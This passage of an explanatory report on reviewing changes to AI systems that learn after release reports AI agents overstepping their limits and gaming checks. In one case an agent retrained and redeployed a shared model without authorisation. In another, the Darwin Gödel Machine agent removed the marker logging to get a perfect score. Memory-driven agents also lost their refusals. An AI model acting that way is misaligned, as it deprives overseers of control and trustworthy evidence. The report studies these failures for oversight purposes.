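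Among other changes, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. An operator deciding which changes are too minor to review faces the same difficulty, because the size of an edit may not predict how much it changes behaviour.

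### Irregular: a repair that replaced the model

In the first experiment, an agent changed a model's weights when it had been asked only for a working application. Irregular, an AI security company, used one model for two jobs. One copy ran an application that translated plain English into a query language for tables of data, and another ran the coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint, which can suit organisations that run their own models and want to use one capable model for several purposes.

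Irregular had made up the query language, which it called kelp, and the application initially scored 0% on held-out queries. The company told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The task did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to all three, along with the application's code and some evaluation tools.

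Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that an agent had identified a shared model as the source of errors, retrained it and put the new version into service. This replaced the model used by the application and by every future copy of the agent. Retraining is an ordinary way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, so the agent's choice was reasonable engineering, but nobody had authorised a change to a component that other services shared.

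Irregular also varied the conditions and found that agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application offered an obvious fix in its own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. An operator can therefore lower the risk by removing access that a maintenance job does not need. The result does not show how often this would happen in a typical company, because the researchers deliberately put the weights, the training tools and the route to deployment within the agent's reach.

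Two further tests looked at side effects. In one, the retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In the other, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both effects spread to every service and agent that used the model. The update would have looked successful to a reviewer who checked only whether the application now translated queries correctly. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how the operator evaluates and approves the result.

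An agent can edit a model's weights while engineers control which changes are released. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent that edits the weights of a large recommendation system and evaluated more than 2,000 configurations of edits. The agent measures promising edits again on data from other days and discards those whose effects reverse. Engineers then choose which candidates to test on live users and use the results to decide what to release. The agent may deploy an edited model only after an engineer approves it.

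### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a perfect score from a disabled check

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that rewrites its own code. It starts with one coding agent, built around a model whose weights do not change. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent analyzes its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

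The incident came from a side experiment with a different goal. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes hallucinated tool use when its input grew very long. It wrote out a tool request and a result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when none had run. The researchers asked the system to fix this fault in itself.

The agent's software inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. To measure progress, the researchers searched the model's own text for those markers, since a marker there meant that the model had imitated a tool result. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for a log without hallucination, and then up to one more if every call to the model used a tool. The maximum average was 2.0.

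After 150 rounds, agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67 out of 2.0, and had made some real progress. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0, but it had removed the code that logged the markers the check looked for, so the model could go on hallucinating undetected.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents because they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see them. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the check relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. Wei and colleagues' ban on editing the records used in a final assessment would have covered those markers. An operator could apply the ban by having the computer that runs the tools keep its own log of their use.

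A false score can also affect later versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents when it chooses which one to modify next, so an agent that raises its score by cheating is more likely to become the basis for later versions. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations may keep favouring updates that cause them.

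The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits, so the cheating did no outside harm. They could trace its source because they kept a record of all the code changes. The agents also could not edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. A later version, the Hyperagents system described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), makes the procedure for modifying the agents editable too, which leaves a reviewer fewer fixed parts to rely on.

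### Misevolution: safety lost during ordinary learning

The cases so far each concern one system. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows. They called self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call that study the first empirical evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour through self-improvement.

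One experiment followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It stored the experience and came to associate refunds with good ratings. Customers had no reason to complain about unreasonable refunds, because the business paid for them, so user feedback would have reinforced the mistake.

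A larger test covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did whatever had earned good ratings in their memories, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience, not how often agents would acquire it in normal use.

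Another agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code after learning to fix software. It worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and stored the strategies it drew from them. In a test of 160 malicious requests, it refused 99.4% before the learning and 54.4% with the stored strategies. A reviewer who tested only its programming would have had no reason to look for this change.

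The workflow change looked even more harmless, but refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after it. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent tackled coding tasks, and settled on having it make three independent attempts and combine them into one answer. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed attempt. When the request was for malware, that attempt was often more dangerous, such as a program that really contacted an attacker's server when another attempt had only printed a message pretending to.

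Safety declined more gradually in models retrained by solving coding problems they had set themselves, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers tested these models every ten steps for 200 steps. A separate agent, trained to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Agents created safety problems when they reused tools in a new setting. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive designed to write files outside its folder. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. In some, the tool itself was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test did not include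 agents that built no tools, so it does not show how much of the danger came from storing tools.

Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The best of six models refused in only 7.28% of 371 cases. Explicitly instructing agents to assess the project's safety before starting raised that figure to 69%. Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification. Its security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the agent's self-update mechanism.

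Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies for the other changes. They told the agent with stored strategies to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and added a reminder about safety to the step that combined the three attempts. Both helped, but neither restored the original behaviour:

| Change | Measure, on requests for malicious code | Before | After learning | With the remedy |
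|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored strategies | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Extra safety training for one of the retrained models had a similarly small effect, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An operator who corrects a harmful learned change therefore needs to compare the repaired system with the approved baseline, because all of these remedies look successful when compared with the damaged version.

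## Deciding which learned changes need review

Shao and colleagues' customer service agent went wrong after it stored a single unreasonable refund, so an operator cannot assume small changes are harmless. But no one can study every memory entry as closely as a new checkpoint. An operator can stop the system from learning in service, let it learn within an approved range (a set of future changes authorised in advance, with the tests each must pass), or review each change as it arises. Regulators already use versions of these policies in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. An operator can apply different policies to different parts of the same system.

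### No learning in service

The simplest policy is to keep the system as it was when its operator approved it. The developer can still collect data from live use, train a new version elsewhere and test it, but the new version reaches users only after somebody proposes it as an ordinary release.

Aviation regulators have so far built their guidance around models that stay fixed in use. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Tests done before approval apply to a model only while it stays unchanged, so they cover just the starting version of a model that learns in use. Neither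 agency permanently ruled out learning in flight, but an applicant seeking approval for it would have no settled method of showing that it was safe.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives similar advice about software agents, ranking the risk of self-improvement by what changes. Choosing or combining existing skills is low risk, writing new skills is medium, editing the agent's own system prompt is high, and updating the model's weights is very high. Roitman advises treating weight-level self-modification as out of scope for production systems, because it could alter an agent's objectives as well as its abilities. New skills are acceptable if the agent first tests them in isolation and a person approves them for the production library.

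Cursor does not follow this advice, since it keeps retraining Composer after release. But Cursor's training system makes those updates, whereas Roitman is most concerned about agents that modify themselves.

An operator can also freeze only part of a system. *EvoAgent* (2026) freezes the weights, the tools, the software that assembles the model's context, and the procedure that generates improvements. The agent may add what a user has explicitly stated to that user's profile, but it must suggest any inferred corrections and wait for confirmation. It can propose changes to skills but cannot make them directly. The system also rejects an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, so an approval for one version cannot be applied to another. ExxonMobil's managers had no such check when they reused their 2012 variance at Torrance.

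Freezing a system keeps the evidence from its last review valid and spares the operator from testing a system that keeps changing. It also leaves the system's faults in place until the next release. For example, a frozen coding assistant will keep recommending a library function after the library's maintainers have withdrawn it. A compromise is to revise the harness and leave the weights alone, which, as Wei and colleagues point out, spares the operator from retraining the model and managing extra checkpoints.

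An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. One agent in Shao and colleagues' study refused far fewer malicious requests when only its stored strategies had changed. Roitman's ranking is a reasonable guide to how hard a change is to inspect and undo, but a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An operator who wants a deployed system to learn nothing has to freeze its memory too, or at least stop the memory from influencing actions that matter.

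### Learning within an approved range

A medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Under a December 2022 law, it can skip this step if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised along with the device.

The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, and it covers all three main routes to the US market, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. It recommends the same three parts as an FDA text of the same title from December 2024:

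- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
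- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

Under the protocol that the FDA recommends, if a new version fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, to guard against gradual drift. Changing the plan generally requires going back to the FDA, so a manufacturer cannot quietly lower a pass mark that proves hard to meet. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

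The FDA's 2024 text illustrates the limits with invented devices. One recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrains the device but substitutes another reference standard because it cannot use the one named in the protocol. This requires a new submission, even though the plan included the change itself. Another device checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer uses the same images to train it to find collapsed lungs, which it does just as accurately. This also requires a new submission, because the plan the agency approved did not include that task.

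Unlike the aviation guidance, the FDA guidance covers devices that learn continuously and install their own updates. The agency says it will consider plans for these devices, and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change.

One careful review can cover many releases, which appeals to operators of fast-learning systems. A hypothetical coding assistant that releases 4.8 checkpoints a day would produce 1,752 a year. Software could test each one against the same plan, and people would be needed only for those that fell outside it. This works only if a bad change can fail the tests. In a study cited by Zhou and colleagues, Ye and colleagues examined EvoMap, a network on which agents share what they have learned, and found that more than 84% of the approved items had passed the quality checks with vacuous tests.

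An approved range also suits narrow systems better than general-purpose ones. A device that looks for misplaced feeding tubes performs one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each image. The maker of a general-purpose agent would struggle to list the improvements it expects, let alone set a pass mark for each.

### The European rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, and Article 43(4) requires another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

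Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews the plan itself, whereas the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems, including most of those used in hiring, carry out their own conformity assessment. Such a provider may have set and approved the range of allowed changes without outside review.

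Article 15(4) adds a duty that applies even to changes the provider has planned. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system might favour graduates of one university and then learn from the careers of the people it helped to hire. Its data would include few graduates of other universities, and so little evidence that could correct the bias. The refund habit grew through a similar loop, although customer service agents and coding assistants would not usually count as high-risk.

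The definition of a substantial modification has two conditions, so an unforeseen change does not automatically require a new assessment. A system could find an unexpected way of doing its job and still comply with every requirement. But the provider would have to notice the change and work out whether it affected compliance. The Act does not specify how detailed a description of future changes must be. It requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification.

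The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider should check whether the postponement has become law for its type of system before relying on any of these dates.

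### Strategies that nobody foresaw

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples comes close to the problem of a novel strategy. A monitor sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor detects real emergencies about as well as the original. The manufacturer retrains it by the agreed method and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The FDA would require a new submission before the manufacturer could offer this ability to hospitals, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

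The manufacturer in this example notices the change because the monitor can do something new. It might not notice if the monitor used a new strategy to produce the expected result. Suppose the retrained monitor has learned that nurses measure a patient's blood pressure more often when they are worried, and uses the frequency of readings as a warning sign. It could meet both pass marks and go into service under the plan, but the warning sign would disappear in a hospital where a machine takes the readings on a fixed schedule.

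A range defined only by results allows any strategy that achieves them, including ones that nobody has examined. The range can also specify which tools, data and actions the system may use. Roitman recommends restricting an agent that writes its own skills to tools it already has permission to use, and argues that the agent then cannot exceed its original scope.

That claim is too strong. Roitman's own example of an agent exceeding its scope is a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. An agent with an approved tool for sending one email could build that skill by calling the tool repeatedly. The operator would need to limit how many emails the agent sends and to whom, as well as which tools it can use.

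An approved range can therefore cover an unforeseen strategy in a limited sense. If a coding agent can read a customer's files but not change them, it cannot delete any of them, however it searches. This protection does not depend on predicting the strategy, but it covers only the harm that the limit prevents. The agent might still confidently give the customer a wrong answer. A plan also cannot include test results for a method that did not exist when the plan was written. The cautious course is to require that the method stay unchanged as a condition of the range, so that a new strategy goes to a reviewer even if it meets every other condition.

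### Screening each change: the nuclear rule

Reviewers who assess each change separately do not have to predict what the system will learn, because they can examine the change itself and the evidence for it. But there are many changes, so in practice this policy depends on a quick way to identify those that need a full review.

American nuclear plants decide which changes need review under 10 CFR 50.59, a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The operator may change the plant or its procedures without the NRC's prior approval if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications (the operating limits in the plant's licence) and meets none of the regulation's eight criteria for requiring approval.

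Four of the criteria deal with known dangers. The operator needs approval for a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed in the report, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Two more cover changes that could create new dangers, either a type of accident not covered in the report or a malfunction with a different result from those it covers. Another covers changes that would exceed or alter the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last covers departures from the calculation methods used in the report to show that the plant was safe.

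Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC adds a preliminary screening. An engineer checks whether the change could harm a function that the safety analysis relies on. If not, the engineer records why, and the change does not need to be evaluated against the eight criteria. Otherwise, the plant's staff evaluate the change against the criteria in writing. The operator keeps the evaluations and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

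Two features of this rule would carry over well to learned changes. First, the allowance for a "minimal" increase applies only to accidents and malfunctions already in the report. If a change creates the possibility of a new type of accident, the operator must seek approval even if no one has shown that the risk has risen. An AI operator could likewise accept small increases in the rate of a known failure but send any change that could cause a new kind of failure to a reviewer. Second, the rule treats a new method of calculation as a change in its own right, because a plant can appear safer when only the calculation has changed. The perfect score of Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly came from a change to how it was measured.

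### San Onofre: a screening that went wrong

The weakness of the nuclear rule is that the plant's own staff do the screening, with the information they have at the time. Southern California Edison (SCE) applied the rule when it replaced the steam generators at two reactors at San Onofre, California. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, making steam that drives the turbines. The tubes are therefore one of the barriers that contain radioactive material.

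Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the replacements, which went into service in 2010 and 2011. They had to fit the existing plant and do the same job, but they had more tubes, made of a more corrosion-resistant alloy, along with different supports and no central support column. The NRC granted SCE's requests to amend some technical specifications, but SCE concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that the new design as a whole did not need prior approval.

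On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after less than a year of operation. The operators shut the reactor down, and inspectors found that neighbouring tubes had been rubbing against each other. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Steam had flowed past the upper part of the tubes fast enough to make them vibrate, and the supports did not hold them firmly in the direction they moved. Mitsubishi's computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the flow. Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, never restarted either, and SCE closed the plant permanently in June 2013.

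People disagreed about whether SCE should have applied for approval of the whole design. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued in 2012 that the changes were too extensive to make without a licence amendment. That July, NRC inspectors reported that SCE had appropriately reviewed the major design changes under the rule, but they left open whether it had justified using different calculation methods. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed a chance to question SCE's evaluation during a 2009 inspection, and that NRC staff were divided about whether an amendment had been necessary. A licensing board had ruled in May 2013 that the NRC's handling of a plan to restart Unit 2 amounted to a licence amendment and entitled the public to a hearing. That ruling did not cover the original replacement, and the Commission set it aside after the plant closed.

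The screening may also have influenced the design. In a report on the causes, made public in 2013, Mitsubishi described changes that its designers had considered and rejected. One difficulty was that the changes might have made the generators harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. SCE replied that it would never have installed equipment it believed to be unsafe. Still, a company has a reason to avoid a change that would trigger a long review if an alternative would need almost none. An AI developer would have the same reason to describe a new method as a small improvement to the old one.

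It is hard to know whether an application would have prevented the leak, because NRC reviewers might have questioned the flow model or accepted it as SCE did. But the case shows that a screening can repeat an error from the design work. The model that made the tubes look stable also made the new generators appear to create no new danger. If an AI operator screens a checkpoint with the same measures the developers used to train it, the screening can fail for the same reason.

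SCE had reason to be careful when comparing the new generators with the old equipment. In a 2004 letter to Mitsubishi, which Senator Barbara Boxer released in 2013, an SCE executive warned that the new generators would not be "like-for-like replacements". Although they did the same job, their design was somewhat different in ways that turned out to matter.

### Four questions about a learned change

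A workable policy for a learning system can borrow from each of these regimes. Gong and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards for updates that affect more of the system, last longer or spread further. Zhou and colleagues would let an agent store a fact about one repository with little review, as long as it checks the fact again before using it, but might require a revised tool or harness to pass integration tests and new tasks. A reviewer can decide how much review an update needs by asking four questions.

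1. Does the change touch the reward, the tests or the gate? If so, the usual evidence about the change is suspect, because the change may have altered how the operator collects it. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues that found tampering with the harness in several self-improving systems, and some of the edits survived in the ancestry of the agent that was finally selected as best.

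2. Have the means changed, or only the success rate? The means are the steps the system takes: the tools it uses and in what order, the information it relies on, and the point at which it asks for help. A familiar action put to a new purpose, like Composer's clarifying questions, also counts.

3. Does the change involve new tools, permissions or people? This includes permissions that exist only in practice. Gong and colleagues describe an agent that has often been rewarded for trusting a particular colleague, and gradually treats familiarity as authorisation. Nobody has edited its formal permissions, but somebody now has more power over it. The question also covers people newly exposed to the system's actions, such as a robot's co-workers when it reuses a fast reaching movement that it learned in an empty room.

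4. Can the operator reverse the effects? The effects in question are those on the outside world, not the stored change itself.

The second question, whether a change introduces a new means, is the hardest to apply because the answer depends on how much detail the operator uses to describe behaviour. Every new checkpoint differs from the last in some detail, so every change would count as a new means at the finest level, while none would if the description were as broad as "it fixes bugs". The operator has to choose a level of detail and write it down in advance, much as a plant needs a written specification before it can call a part a replacement in kind. For a coding assistant, a sensible start would be a list of the usual methods for each common task, with the tools and permissions each method uses.

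The answers determine which of four treatments a change gets. A change that affects the reward, the tests or the gate goes to a reviewer independent of the team that built the system. Any other change that brings new means, tools, permissions or people gets a full review. If only the success rate has changed, the new version can go through the automatic tests of an approved range, but a person should look at the results first if the effects would be hard to reverse. A correction to a stored fact that leaves the system's methods alone needs only a log entry. When an answer is in doubt, the operator should choose the stricter treatment. The person who decides should not be responsible for the release date.

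### Four examples

The following changes are all invented, and happen to the same hypothetical coding assistant.

| Learned change | Touches reward, tests or gate? | New means? | New tools, permissions or people? | Effects reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory entry records that a project has moved its documentation to another folder | No | No | No | Yes | Log it |
| A checkpoint fixes more bugs at the first attempt, by the usual steps | No | No | No | Mostly | Automatic tests of the approved range |
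| A checkpoint repairs failed builds by upgrading the project's outside software packages | No | Yes | Yes, code from new outside suppliers | Partly | Full review |
| The assistant edits its harness so that commands which run out of time no longer count as failures | Yes | No | No | The edit is, the missing records are not | Independent review |

The documentation entry could still be wrong, but the assistant would find out as soon as it looked in the folder. An entry that gave the address of a live database would not belong in this class, because a mistake in it could do real damage.

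The operator needs evidence that the checkpoint that fixes more bugs still takes the same steps as the current version, and a higher success rate does not provide it. The operator would have to compare which tools the two versions use, how often they edit files and when they ask questions. The assistant edits files in 60% of its sessions, so a large change in that figure would suggest that something other than its skill had changed. Numerical thresholds would determine how large a change should count.

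The package upgrades are the most awkward case. When a build (the step that turns source code into a working program) fails, the current assistant traces the error and corrects the code. The new checkpoint often upgrades every outside package the project uses instead, and many errors disappear. Suppose all 50 of the operator's behaviour measures improve, including repair time, the share of edits users keep and the number of complaints. A gate that used only those measures would release the checkpoint immediately.

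The change should still get a full review, because the operator chose the 50 measures for an assistant that corrected code. None of them measures how many packages the assistant has replaced or whether the new ones are secure. Tests can easily miss this kind of problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues of 1,030 usable records of coding agents' work. In that study, 170 patches passed the available functional tests but left out protections, fixed a flaw inadequately or introduced a new one. The San Onofre generators were also better than the old ones in some ways their buyers cared about, such as resistance to corrosion.

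This rule delays changes that users want, and a developer could object that the largest improvements often come from new methods. If the review takes two days, users will have worse repairs for two days. But the reviewer can approve a method with a limit, such as requiring the assistant to ask before it upgrades a package. The method then joins the approved baseline, and later checkpoints can use it within that limit without another full review.

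Although it looks like the smallest of the four, the edit to the harness would raise the assistant's measured success rate without fixing any more bugs, and every later checkpoint would be compared with the inflated figure. An engineer might defend the edit because a command can time out on a slow server even when the assistant made no mistake. If the operator agrees that slow servers distort the results, its own engineers can change how they count timeouts and then remeasure the old and new versions by the same rule.

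## Detecting a change in behaviour and setting the threshold

The hypothetical checkpoint that upgrades packages would improve all 50 of its operator's measures, so nobody would send it to a reviewer unless the logs showed that its methods had changed. To detect such a change, the operator has to choose what to record, which version to compare with, which statistical test to run, and how large a difference to flag. Recording comes first because a test can only detect changes in what the operator has recorded.

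### What to record

The easiest things to record are outcomes, such as whether a build passes, whether the user keeps an edit, and whether the user complains. A user's mood can also indicate a problem. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In some of these conversations, AI judges found faults that the users did not seem to have noticed.

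An agent can change its methods while its outcomes stay the same or improve. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting how stored memories affect an agent, therefore scores actions and outcomes separately. It counts an action as changed if the agent picks a different tool, gives the tool different arguments (such as another file name), or organises its calls differently. It then checks whether the change affected security or the task. An agent with a new strategy may act differently long before it does any harm, so an operator who logs only outcomes would miss the earliest warning.

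The order of actions matters too. *Agent Drift* (2026) compares how often an agent uses each tool, what values it passes to them, and the order in which it calls them. It compares order using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Suppose the coding assistant used to repair a build by reading the error log, editing a file and running the tests, but now upgrades the packages and runs the tests. Deleting the first step and replacing the second with the upgrade turns the old sequence into the new one, so the distance is 2.

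An operator that holds the model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why this can be useful. Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model on medical advice, a varying share of which was subtly harmful, and then tested it on unrelated questions, such as whether it would decline more access than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, a version trained on 75% harmful advice answered much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same version gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. The activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

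Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so the result does not show how often reasoning hides a learned change in a commercial product. But operators shorten reasoning to save money, and a change that the longer reasoning had hidden could then appear. The log should therefore record the reasoning setting, the type of request, the server, and the versions of the model, harness and memory. The agent must not be able to edit this log, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check showed.

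### Which version to compare with

An operator should compare each new checkpoint with both the previous one and the approved baseline, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. This is harder for the many operators who build agents on another company's model, because that company may change the model without telling them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o to evaluate an agent's work. The effect under study was strong in May 2026 but absent from all eight runs in June, although the procedure and the model's dated name were the same. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, an inference that OpenAI has not confirmed.

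A baseline recorded on the old model is unreliable after such a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that it can produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. The paper's remedy is for the operator to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one before returning the agent to service.

An operator can check cheaply for unannounced updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply, which show how likely each candidate token was. These values vary between identical requests, so they averaged them over ten replies from each version and tested whether the averages differed. This test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found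 37 likely changes. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly checks on one model would cost about 14 cents a year.

The same sensitivity makes the method useless for deciding which of an operator's own checkpoints need review. Retraining always changes the weights, so the method would flag nearly every release without showing how the model's behaviour had changed.

Both versions also have to be measured under the same conditions. Kaplan's measurements of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, which is more than many of the changes an operator would want to find. He recommends a null test, in which the operator compares a version with itself. If there are 50 measures and the statistical test wrongly flags 5% of them, a null test should produce two or three flags. If it regularly produces ten, the measures are noisier than the calculations assume, and the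 operator should fix that before trusting any other comparison.

### Comparing named measures

The simplest test takes one measure, such as the share of sessions in which the assistant edits files, and compares it between two versions. The operator sets a significance level, which is the chance of flagging a difference when nothing has changed. The power of the test is its chance of flagging a real change of a given size. If the two versions have rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of sessions needed from each is approximately

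*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*z*₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. *z*₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. They add up to 2.8, which is why Kaplan gives the smallest change he can reliably detect as 2.8 standard errors. For a fall from 60% to 58%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4836 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,500 sessions per version. The table gives results for other falls in the hypothetical assistant's edit rate, all with 80% power.

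| Edit rate falls from 60% to | Sessions per version at the 5% level | Sessions per version at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,500 | 3,300 |
| 58% | 9,500 | 20,600 |
| 59.7% | 420,000 | 910,000 |

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of sessions required. An operator that releases a checkpoint every five hours would need 84,000 sessions an hour on each version to detect the fall to 59.7% before the next release. Few operators could reach that number, so changes of this size will usually pass review undetected.

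The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one programmer's sessions resemble each other. Kaplan handled the same problem by treating each question and its paraphrases as one unit. A standard correction multiplies the number of sessions needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per user and *r* is the correlation between the same user's sessions. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 9,500 sessions become about 18,000.

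Testing more measures also produces more false flags. The hypothetical operator would make 240 comparisons a day by testing fifty measures on each of 4.8 daily checkpoints. At the 5% level, about 12 of those comparisons would be false flags even if the assistant never changed. At 0.1%, there would be about one false flag every four days. Related measures tend to cross the threshold together, so the false flags may arrive in bursts, but the average rate is the same.

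At the stricter level, the test for a fall to 58% needs about 20,600 sessions per version. If the operator kept to 9,500, the test's power would drop from 80% to about 31%. But the stricter level can make each flag much more likely to reflect a real change. Suppose that two of the day's 240 comparisons involve a real change, and that the operator collects enough sessions to keep 80% power. At the 5% level, the operator would get on average 1.6 true flags and about 12 false ones a day, so only one flag in eight would be real, compared with nearly nine in ten at the 0.1% level.

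Combining all the measures into one score avoids the multiple comparisons but can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score did not change even though two of them had clearly shifted. If one of 50 equally weighted measures falls by 10 points, the average falls by only 0.2 points. The index in *Agent Drift* combines twelve measures and has the same weakness, so an operator who uses such an index should also test each measure separately.

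When a comparison flags no change, the report to the reviewer should state how large a change the test could have missed. With 1,500 sessions per version, the operator would detect a fall to 55% four times in five, but a fall to 58% only about one time in five. Most of the time, then, a report on the smaller fall would correctly say "no significant change" but would reassure people more than it should.

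### Comparing whole outputs

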